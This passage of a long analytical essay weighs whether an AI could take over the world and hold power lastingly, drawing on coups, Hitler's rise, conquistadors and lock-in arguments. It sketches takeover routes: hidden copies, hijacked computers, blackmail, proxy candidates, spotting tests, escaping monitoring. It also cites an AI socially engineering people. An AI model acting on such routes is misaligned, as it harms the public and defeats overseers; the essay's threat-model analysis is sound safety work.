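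The lower bar applies to catastrophe, not to lasting control. But Sotala expects a catastrophe to weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate or plan ahead. A later AI would face weaker opponents and need less of an advantage to take lasting control.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

James Fodor has argued that takeover scenarios by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and others skip the practical difficulties. Scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, yet progress has not obviously sped up, so adding millions of artificial researchers might achieve less than expected. Manufacturing can also be slow. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to full production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Fodor also doubts that an AI communicating by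 text or video could inspire the loyalty that Napoleon or Hitler did. An AI that relied on money could find its accounts frozen, and one that held territory could face a blockade.

The usual reply about weapons is that long development times partly reflect how new a project is and how urgently its builders work. In 1940, North American Aviation rolled out the first prototype of the P-51 Mustang 102 days after the order, although it still lacked an engine. An AI would also need only one of many possible technologies to depend more on thought than on testing. This reply is weak for the most exotic weapons, since the Mustang's builders had a factory and used methods they largely understood. A better answer to Fodor is that a takeover may not require new weapons if people have already given AI systems control of existing ones. Fodor's objections are therefore strongest against an AI that starts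 with nothing and has to move fast, and they weaken as AI is deployed more widely.

Grace doubts that intelligence itself gives as large an advantage as people often assume. The usual argument is that humans rule other species because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI would rule humans. Grace thinks humans are powerful mostly because they share what they learn and accumulate it over generations. A Stone Age genius might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Within a society, too, intelligence seems to bring only modest advantages. Grace roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

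Grace does not accept the reply that people vary too little in intelligence for these comparisons to reveal much, because the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is often large. In chess, for example, computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not match the world champion until 1997.

A more convincing objection is that Grace's examples are about individuals. Von Neumann could not make a million copies of himself or work on a thousand projects at once. Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking matters. She writes that a set of AIs only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at learning from human knowledge and at coordinating. If power comes from sharing knowledge and working together,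 those two abilities should worry people more than a high IQ.

Defenders of the takeover argument add that companies will not stop at systems slightly better than people, so a later generation could be strong enough even if the first is not. But people would gain experience and better tools in the meantime, so an AI would have to be more capable to take control. A soldier today could defeat far more swordsmen than a medieval knight could, but no soldier can conquer a country alone, because other people have guns too. Grace points out that AI systems may also lack much of what gives people power. They cannot own property or vote, the money they earn goes to their owners, and people have good reason to distrust them.

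Finally, Grace observes that much the same argument would show that corporations are about to destroy the world. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual can, yet people have mostly kept them under control. The best reply is that a corporation depends on employees who can quit, leak its plans or refuse to carry them out. A corporation whose staff were all copies of one AI might not have that weakness.

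## What do human dictators and conquerors show?

Critics of Ball often point to dictators, who took over whole countries with ordinary human minds. The philosopher Toby Ord argues similarly in an extract from *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, which Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). To people who assume that an AI would need robots to seize control, Ord replies that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each came to rule vast territories "by using words to convince millions of others", who fought for them. Minds of human-level intelligence have therefore already gained a substantial share of the world's power, and Ord thinks we should assume that far more intelligent ones could too.

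Ord also sketches a route in which an AI hides thousands of copies of itself around the internet, takes over millions of poorly protected computers and steals from their owners' bank accounts. It then pays, blackmails or persuades people to work for it. Human criminals have already done all of this online. By this point the AI would be about as powerful as a rich criminal underworld and much harder to get rid of. But no criminal underworld has come close to ruling the world, so most of the difficulty is in the next stage. Ord lists several possibilities for it, such as inventing weapons or manipulating the leaders of major powers, but does not work any of them out.

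The comparison shows that a ruler needs no unusual strength. It shows less about persuasion, because "using words" covers both persuading people and giving them orders. An order works largely because the recipient expects other people to enforce it. Stalin rose mainly by controlling who got which job in the Communist Party, and once in power he could give orders. An AI that started without power would have to win people over first. Also, none of Ord's three examples ruled the world; the Soviet Union had about 7% of the world's population in 1950.

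### How Hitler came to power

Hitler is the obvious person to test this on, since many people believe that he talked his way to power. The main steps were these:

| Step | What it mostly depended on |
|---|---|
| 1919–1923: joins a tiny party and becomes its leader, largely through his speeches | Persuasion |
| November 1923: tries to seize power by force in Munich and fails, but is free again by the end of 1924 | Violence, then lenient authorities |
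| 1925–1928: rebuilds the party across Germany but wins less than 3% of the vote | Organisation |
| 1929–July 1932: the Depression strikes and the Nazi vote rises above 37% | Luck, organisation, propaganda and street violence |
| January 1933: President Hindenburg appoints him chancellor | Cooperation of elites |
| February–March 1933: an emergency decree and the Enabling Act give him dictatorial powers | Luck, violence and cooperation of elites |
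| June–August 1934: he has rivals killed, Hindenburg dies and the army swears loyalty to him | Violence, luck and cooperation of elites |

Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted a ban on his speaking in public, and March 1933. At least 4.5 million people attended. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, estimated how many votes these appearances won. They paired areas within ten kilometres of a Hitler speech with similar areas he had not visited, and compared how the vote changed from one election to the next. The visits had almost no effect on the Nazi vote in the parliamentary elections.

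The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hitler flew to 21 events in a six-day campaign, while his opponent, Hindenburg, did not campaign. The speeches gained Hitler one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies, according to IFLScience, but he still lost. Before the 1930 election, his visits instead cut turnout by about 2.4 percentage points, mostly at the Communists' expense, which fits other historians' accounts of Nazi violence keeping opponents at home.

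Persuasion still mattered to Hitler, who would not have led the party if he had been a poor speaker. Selb and Munzert measured only what a visit added to everything else the Nazis were doing locally, so their result is weak evidence about Nazi propaganda as a whole. But the party's rise from under 3% to over 37% of the vote in four years came with the Depression, and Hitler's visits made little measurable difference to it.

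Hitler became chancellor through persuasion rather than votes. In August 1932, just after the Nazis' best result in a free election, Hindenburg refused to appoint him. By November the Nazi vote had fallen to 33%. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who wanted to return to government, then persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. Only two other Nazis joined the first cabinet, and Papen expected the conservatives around Hitler to control him.

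Four weeks later an arsonist burned down the parliament building. The Nazis blamed a Communist plot, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties and let the police lock up opponents. Hitler needed two-thirds of the votes cast to pass the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament. The Nazis and their nationalist partners had about 340 of the 647 seats. Many opposition members had been arrested or had fled, but 340 was still only 63% of the 538 members who voted. The Catholic Centre Party supplied the missing votes while Nazi stormtroopers stood around the hall, and the act passed by 444 to 94.

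If Hitler had been more persuasive, he might have won Hindenburg over in August instead of January, but he could not have caused the Depression through persuasion. He also needed a mass party, a private army and powerful people who thought they were using him. That last condition is the most worrying for AI, because people who believe they control a system have good reason to give it more to do.

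### Small forces and large empires

Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century began with much less than Hitler had in 1933. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three of them to argue that a small AI could take over the world without godlike technology. (Daniel Kokotajlo later led the writing of AI 2027.)

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When a larger Spanish force came to arrest Cortés for mounting an illegal expedition, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. A revolt drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, but he returned the next year with a huge army of local allies and captured the city.

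Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, held him hostage, gave orders through him and eventually killed him. In the years up to 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

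Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, very little information at the start, and serious divisions in its own ranks. Technology alone can't explain the result. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. They would have lacked the Europeans' experience. The Spanish had already conquered other places, Pizarro copied much of Cortés's method, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for about a century.

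Many readers objected that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed a very large part of the native population, and an epidemic destroys a chain of command as well as reducing an army's numbers. Kokotajlo at first partly agreed and added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. Events in Mexico support withdrawing it, since Cortés was ruling through the emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, however, plague and civil war had both weakened the empire before Pizarro reached the emperor. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, but he took only ports, so the caveat still seems worth keeping for the conquest of whole empires.

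Cortés also depended on local allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Much of the war was a rebellion by peoples who hated Aztec rule, and the Spaniards joined it. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was crucial and builds the AI scenario around it. In that scenario, one group of humans with AI advisers defeats another, rather than robots fighting humans, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, did end up under Spanish rule in breach of their treaties. But more Spaniards kept crossing the Atlantic, and new epidemics kept killing the people who might have driven them out. Cortés and Pizarro may also have owed their first audiences to their claim to speak for a distant king. An AI acting against its owners' wishes would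 have no such backer, unless it could pass itself off as speaking for a company or a government.

Anyone who picks three conquerors from history can be accused of picking winners. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests by neighbouring countries within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. The first point is good, but the second understates the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. One Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Afonso failed to take Aden, and in China and Japan the Portuguese could do little more than trade on terms the local rulers accepted.

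The comparison with AI is weakest on experience. Pizarro had learned from Cortés, while the Incas had apparently never heard what happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro walk past their forts to meet an emperor whose attendants carried no weapons. An AI would know every recorded conquest and coup in detail, but so would its opponents, who also built it and can study it before it acts. Kokotajlo grants that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. The conquistadors provide no evidence for that, though it may be true, because on Kokotajlo's own account they weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered.

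### Those who tried and failed

Ord's examples show that an ordinary human mind can gain enormous power. To estimate how likely that is, we also need to count the people who tried and failed. Coups are the best-documented attempts. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) reports 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies. Plotters therefore succeeded in 54% of the coups they launched, or 41% of all cases if conspiracies are included.

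These even odds apply to a select group, because Powell and Thyne count only attempts by soldiers or other elites who already belong to the state. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that such people rarely strike without some assurance of success. The plots with the worst prospects are therefore mostly missing from the figures. The same work counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). About half succeeded, so the average chance of a successful coup in a given country in a given year was about 2%. Coups are also concentrated in certain places. Only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts were in Europe, and four of those succeeded.

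The standard for success is also low, since a coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. The men who removed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 count as failures because they lasted only three days, but a junta that fell after two weeks would count as a success. Lasting control is far harder to achieve. A coup also delivers only one country, although the right country might be a very good base for taking control of others.

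Most failed coups fail because too few soldiers obey the plotters. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, moved against the president and lost because he couldn't win enough support in the army. In *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, a review of research on revolutions, Katz (2026) quotes the historian Crane Brinton's claim that no government has fallen to attackers while it could still use its armed forces effectively. An AI that could only send messages would be in a worse position than Dia, who at least held office, but one that already ran a country's military communications would be in a position more like a general's.

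Nobody has counted the outsiders who dreamed of ruling their country and ended up as cranks, minor officials or prisoners, but there must be a great many for each Hitler or Lenin. Outsiders' success rate is more relevant to an AI that starts outside the state, and it is certainly much lower than 50%.

### Luck, skill and the times

Perhaps successful dictators and conquerors were simply in the right place at the right time. Hitler had much the same talents and opinions in 1928, when his party won less than 3% of the vote, as in 1932. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within two months, and by the end of the year Lenin was running Russia. If circumstances determine who becomes a leader, greater intelligence would not reliably put someone in power.

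*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay posted on LessWrong, grew out of a debate on this question. The writer's opponent argued that power is something like an efficient market, in which people notice strange new moves and push back, so easy routes to the top soon close. The writer replies that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and that an AI could spend years failing too. The AI would not have to foresee the crisis either, since Lenin's remark in Zurich shows that he did not foresee his.

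The writer adds that a stable society can be pushed into crisis, that much of Leninism is advice on how to do this, and that AI itself may cause enough unemployment to make that unnecessary. There is less evidence that creating a crisis works than that waiting for one does. Neither Lenin nor Hitler brought about the upheaval that made his rise possible, and an AI that tried to cause a war or a crash would be taking on a second dangerous operation while trying to take control.

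The writer argues that skill must count for something, because an explicit hunger for power on that scale is rare in the population but common among dictators, and because Lenin and Hitler both wrote down their plans years before carrying them out. This argument is weaker than it looks, because lottery winners are also much more likely than other people to have bought a ticket, and buying one takes no skill. To separate skill from luck, we would have to compare the dictators with equally ambitious people who failed. The conquistadors are better evidence, because several of them succeeded by similar methods in different places.

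The essay also suggests that an AI could depend less on luck by backing many candidates and dropping those who make no progress. Suppose each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of taking over a country, independent of the others. If an AI backed 1,000 of them, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But if each also had a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that none did would be only about 0.004%. With 100 candidates, that chance would rise to 37%, but the chance that at least one took power would fall to about 10%. Backing many candidates works if exposure does little damage, for example because the candidates don't know who is helping them or because the help looks like ordinary campaign advice. Otherwise, it mostly gives the AI more ways to be caught.

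### How much power a dictator really has

One can also doubt that dictators took over in the full sense. A dictator governs through generals, officials and policemen, and has to keep enough of them content. Hitler had the leaders of his own stormtroopers murdered in June 1934 partly because the army, which he still needed, saw them as rivals. Ord's phrase "absolute control" is an exaggeration for any human ruler.

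*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that other people constrained Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon, but argues that this hardly matters. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whole industries, and Stalin got an atomic bomb that way. An AI with that much power over a country could order people to build the factories, power stations and robots it would need to replace them. Dictatorship would then be a step towards lasting control, and the AI would only have to keep its officials obedient until those things were built. The writer expects AI surveillance to make that easier than it was for Stalin.

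This seems right about the scale of what dictators can command, but it is less convincing about results. Stalin could order a bomb, but his authority did not make the physics any easier, and he relied on scientists he could not replace. How long the building would take therefore matters a great deal. Obedience based on fear and favours might well last two years, but over 30 years the AI would face the same plots and succession crises among its human officials as any other regime.

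### How an AI differs from a human claimant

An AI has no body, so nobody can shoot or jail it, though people can shut down the computers it runs on. It also can't address a crowd in person or lead a march. Fodor doubts that text and video can inspire the loyalty that Napoleon did, and most of the people who gave Hitler power dealt with him in person.

An AI also has no legal standing. Hitler was stateless until February 1932, when a Nazi minister in the state of Brunswick gave him a government post that made him a German citizen, which allowed him to run for president. No minister can make an AI a citizen today. It could not be appointed chancellor, inherit a throne or command a regiment in its own name, so it would have to rule through a human proxy or persuade people to change the law. It also has no relatives to marry into powerful families or to install as governors, as Napoleon did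 with his brothers.

A dictator's worst problem is finding lieutenants who are both able and loyal. Where a dictator might appoint his brothers, an AI might be able to fill every such post with copies of itself. Copies would also remove the limit on a politician's time. Hitler managed five appearances in a day at his busiest, in the runoff campaign of 1932, while a popular AI model already talks to millions of people a day and can say something different to each of them. Copies share their weaknesses, however, so a test that exposed one would probably expose all of them, whereas a government that discovers one disloyal general learns little about the others.

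An AI does not grow old, so in principle it could wait decades for a crisis to exploit. In practice it may have less time than Lenin had, because companies often retire and replace their models within a year or so. Waiting would help only if the model escaped the company's control or its successors shared its goals.

The largest difference may be that an AI usually has less secrecy than a human plotter, which helps the defenders. In January 1933 Hitler and Papen met privately at a banker's house in Cologne to discuss a new government. A company, by contrast, can record everything its AI writes, have other systems read it and search the records later. It can also put thousands of copies in staged situations that offer a chance to seize power and see what they do, which nobody could have done with Hitler. This advantage shrinks if a capable AI can tell when it is being tested, and it disappears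 once a copy is running on computers that its makers can't monitor.

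## Could an AI keep power longer than a dictator can?

The best-known dictatorships did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in under 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and it fell apart in 1991. The economist Bryan Caplan uses both examples in a 2005 Econlib post previewing a book chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", and asks whether totalitarian rule is short by nature or whether the world was lucky. If it was luck, later rulers could learn how to last. An AI would lack some of the weaknesses that brought human rulers down, though it might have others.

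### How dictators lose power

A dictator can die without a settled successor, be overthrown by insiders or a revolt, or lose a war. Frightened subordinates make all of these more dangerous by hiding problems until it is too late to deal with them.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. It was clear how 303 of them fell.

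| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, so the top row includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as military takeovers. The table leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Roughly two-thirds of the dictators who served in those years lost power by nonconstitutional means, so insiders removed a little under half of all dictators in the period.

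Insiders are so dangerous because a dictator needs allies, and no court or other independent authority can make either side keep its promises. The allies can protect their share of power only by threatening to replace the dictator. A few dictators, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, gain so much power that this threat stops working. None of the examples in the book was overthrown by his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. An AI that filled every important post with loyal copies of itself would be in a similar position from the start, but it would still face the other threats that can end a regime.

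Bad information works through the other causes in the table, so it has no row of its own. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. He probably would not have done so if he had known what people thought of him. The crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down, protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. He was under arrest within three days, and a firing squad executed him and his wife soon afterwards.

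A regime can outlast its leader, as the Soviet regime did when it lasted 38 years after Stalin's death. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) therefore recorded when autocratic regimes broke down between 1946 and 2010, not just when their leaders changed, and whether a democracy or another autocracy followed.

### How small the risk would have to be

Suppose a ruler has the same chance, h, of losing power every year. The chance of lasting t years is then:

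P = (1 − h)^t

| Yearly risk (h) | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A ruler with a 5% risk of losing power each year lasts 20 years on average. That is a long time for a dictator, but such a ruler would almost never last a century. Lasting control requires a yearly risk very close to zero, and even a ruler who is extremely strong by human standards may not come near that.

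Removing the largest cause of failure is not enough either. If two-thirds of a 5% annual risk comes from insiders, a ruler who eliminates that threat still faces a risk of about 1.7% a year and has less than a 20% chance of lasting a century. An AI would have to deal with nearly every cause, including those that seldom bring down human dictators because something else removes them from power first.

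The formula assumes the risk never changes, but a ruler can use power to reduce it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to last ten years. In that time it makes itself very likely to last another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

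Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first ten years and halves in each of the longer periods that follow. The chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the government is certain to fall eventually, but the periods grow so long that it still has a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Taken literally, this would require the risk to keep falling fast enough, but a regime that didn't meet that condition could still outlast every human institution.

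### What an AI could do about each cause

Caplan thinks that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession, and that rival countries make succession harder to manage. A regime that shuts out the outside world falls behind them. If it stays open enough to keep up, its future leaders meet foreign ideas and may stop believing in the system. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps with succession.

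AI could help a regime keep power much longer, because an AI does not age and can make exact copies of itself. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to closely imitate his personality. Copies of him or of the AI could then have filled every position in the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

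The most detailed version of the argument is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) As MacAskill summarises it, a dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent would first train an AGI whose goal was to enforce it. It would then let the AGI run the country, or build all its military and police machines to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them. Because AIs that keep learning might drift from their goals, it would regularly reload the original AGI and have it check the ones in service.

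Most writing on lock-in is about people who use AI to keep a country, company or alliance dominant. A misaligned AI could use the same methods, and one step might be easier for it. It can start by copying itself, whereas a human ruler must first work out how to give an AI the right goals.

Automation would help prevent coups and revolts by reducing a ruler's reliance on people who could carry them out or let them happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a ruler with an army and police force of loyal machines would need far fewer supporters, and that AI could search enormous amounts of surveillance data for dissenters. A ruler who doubted the machines' loyalty could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and periodically replace the whole workforce with copies of it. Until those machines existed, an AI ruler would depend on human soldiers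 and officials, who can refuse orders.

In the longer run, a regime might be able to design its subjects to support it sincerely, so that it would not need to watch them. MacAskill expects that most of the beings alive after AGI will be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. Designing subjects this way would remove the threat of revolt more thoroughly than surveillance could, but it relies on technology that does not exist and would do little about adults already alive.

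Copies could also give a ruler better information. Human officials may hide a failed harvest because they could be fired or killed for reporting it. A copy of the ruling AI would have less reason to hide it, since it has no family to protect and shares the ruler's goals. But if the AI deleted or retrained copies whose regions did badly, the other copies would have a reason to hide bad news, as a dictator's officials do. The people it ruled would also have reasons to hide information from it, however it treated its copies.

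Rival powers are the hardest cause to remove from inside a country. A world government would have no rivals, which is why Caplan sees movement towards one as the great political danger. In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork.

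MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how a small lead over rivals could become a very large one. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that starts twice as large as its rival and grows at the same rate stays twice as large. Growth that speeds up over time is different. Suppose every economy follows the curve E(t) = e^(t²), and one of them is a single unit of time ahead. The ratio between the two economies is then:

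R(t) = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, although both follow the same growth path. This toy example assumes that growth keeps accelerating and that the follower cannot copy the leader's discoveries or attack while the gap is small.

An AI that did not rule the whole world might still be safe from its rivals if defence became much easier than attack and remained so. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways past them. MacAskill suggests that defenders could keep their advantage once there are no important technologies left to invent, or once rival powers hold different star systems. Neither condition would help an AI that had to survive the next 50 years on Earth.

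### Can an AI stay the same and still keep up?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last more or less forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but people keep changing it, and it "consistently rots".

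The lock-in argument holds up well against part of this objection. Software mostly stops working because the systems around it change, while the stored file stays the same. Damage to the files is easy to guard against by keeping copies. If each of ten copies in different places has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all ten in any given year is one in 10²⁰, provided that someone replaces lost copies every year. Ageing hardware is a separate problem, because files can move to new machines only while someone is making those machines.

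Even if an AI's goals are stored in a file that never changes, they may be a poor guide when the world changes. For example, an AI whose goal was to maximise a company's profits in dollars would have to decide what that meant after it had abolished money. Two identical copies could reach different answers if one had spent ten years running a port and the other ten years fighting rebels. Letting the copies learn would risk such disagreements, but preventing them from learning would leave the AI behind any rival that learned. This is close to Caplan's dilemma, with the copies in place of the dictator's heirs.

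Reloading the original, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, is meant to solve this problem. It should work well while the original can understand what the newer AIs are doing, but after a long period of progress the original might no longer understand them. Madison's ghost would know a great deal about the separation of powers but would need a lot of teaching before ruling on facial recognition, and his teachers could influence his ruling. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that human oversight breaks down once AI systems behave in ways that people can't understand. An old snapshot supervising much more capable successors would have the same difficulty.

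The AI could instead upgrade in small steps and have each version check the next, but small risks add up. If each upgrade has a 0.1% chance of changing the AI's goals without anyone noticing, there is a 63% chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 upgrades. The best way to prevent this drift is to stop upgrading, which would be safe only for a ruler with no serious rivals and little left to discover. Drift is therefore mainly a danger after the AI takes control but before it can safely stop upgrading, which is also when it would have the most enemies.

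### Hidden flaws, rivals and an untested regime

Copying an AI protects it against the loss of any one copy, but not against a flaw in the original, which every copy would share. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" in a state that wins an AI race. Whoever controlled the state's superintelligence could overturn any political or military authority, and might gain that control through a backdoor that an engineer or hacker had inserted. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a cyberattack on an automated army might give the attackers command of it, rather than just disable it.

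Svolik's figures describe the threat from human insiders, who have to recruit one another, and any of them might inform on the rest. Someone with a working backdoor, however, could turn a whole army of AI copies at once. An AI would have good reason to search itself for backdoors before it acted, and might use several different designs so that one flaw could not affect them all. But different designs could have different goals, and the AI would again have to worry about whether its subordinates were loyal. The proposal for an AGI-enforced constitution deals with the loss of copies and with gradual drift, but comparing copies with the original would not reveal a flaw that the original already had.

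Under the proposal, enforcers would watch for anyone trying to build a rival AI, but this works only as far as the enforcers can reach. Hanson finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and notes that biologists long thought of bacteria, which compete fiercely, as immortal. Hanson thinks the case for a permanent takeover depends on one system quickly outgrowing everyone else, and considers this unlikely. In a later essay, MacAskill argues that accelerating growth could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. MacAskill also suggests that several powers might bind themselves with treaties that AGI enforces, which could fix much of the future without giving any one AI control of it.

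Nobody has tested any of this over the periods in question. Someone would have to watch a regime for about 3,000 years without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that its yearly risk of failing is no higher than 0.1%. An AI could run simulations instead, but these would only cover the dangers it had thought to include. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast much further ahead and so make fewer mistakes. Chaos would still limit those forecasts, although frequent corrections could make up for much of that.

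*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a concentration of power is not enough to establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available ways of correcting the concentration would fail. The lock-in argument includes a convincing explanation of why ageing and succession would not end an AI's rule, and a fairly good one of why coups and revolts would fail once machines have replaced soldiers and police. It includes much less on how an AI would survive the years before that, or how it could be sure that it had no hidden flaw.

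### A different ruler, but still an AI

Some of these failures would end one AI's rule without returning power to people. If a copy with altered goals overthrew the original, the original would lose control, but humans might be no better able to overrule the copy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz call the equivalent change in human governments a transition from one autocracy to another.

MacAskill, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, counts a feature of the world as locked in when the range of ways it might turn out in the long run has become much smaller. Rulers could come and go within that range, so an AI regime might be as unstable as a series of military juntas and still keep people out of power permanently.

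People would have a better chance of regaining power if the AIs fought each other. Each side might need human workers or soldiers, and a war could damage the surveillance systems that had kept people from organising. People would have to act before one side won, and would still need enough knowledge, equipment and freedom of movement to do so. They would have much less leverage over a regime that had already automated its factories and army.

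## How could persuading people lead to power?

Persuasion gets special attention in arguments about takeover because people can do things for an AI that it cannot do itself, such as hold office, sign a lease or march on a capital. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the worry that an AI might convince humans to act for it before it can act in the world on its own.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, another part of Grace's reading group, Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers only if they substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation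 combined. An AI could be more persuasive than any politician and still fall short of that, because all the politicians, journalists and lawyers together could outargue it. It might still gain power, depending on how it used the ability.

### Why persuasion might matter most at the start

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch 2026), an article for Forethought, argues that AI systems are already about as persuasive as people and could fairly soon become much more persuasive than the best humans. Linch's examples are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, rather than a hypnosis machine. The article argues that superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. Such persuasion could also be catastrophic without a takeover, Linch argues, for example by leading people to believe false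 things while they are deciding what to do about AI. Linch concludes that people should do much more to counter it.

The claim about early routes matters most for takeover, and it is plausible because an AI needs people most at the start. Before it has robots, factories or legal control of anything, almost every physical or official act requires a human. But the claim depends on which abilities arrive first. Linch wrote most of the article before a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research. An AI that could do all of that research might have other routes, such as new technology. It would still need the people in charge to keep trusting it, though good work and a clean record might be enough for that.

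Persuasion plays this kind of supporting role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book's main scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it, gets money and uses people for work it can't do itself. It then releases an engineered disease, and the survivors come to rely on AI because so many workers are dead or ill. Sable never asks anyone to accept it as a ruler. It only has to persuade people while it needs their labor, but the plan also depends on biology that it would have to get right with little testing.

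*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026) lists a July 2026 incident, involving Anthropic, in which an AI socially engineered people, meaning it tricked them into helping. Getting a government to obey is much harder than getting a stranger to help with one task, but there are several quite different ways an AI might try to do it.

### The adviser with a good record

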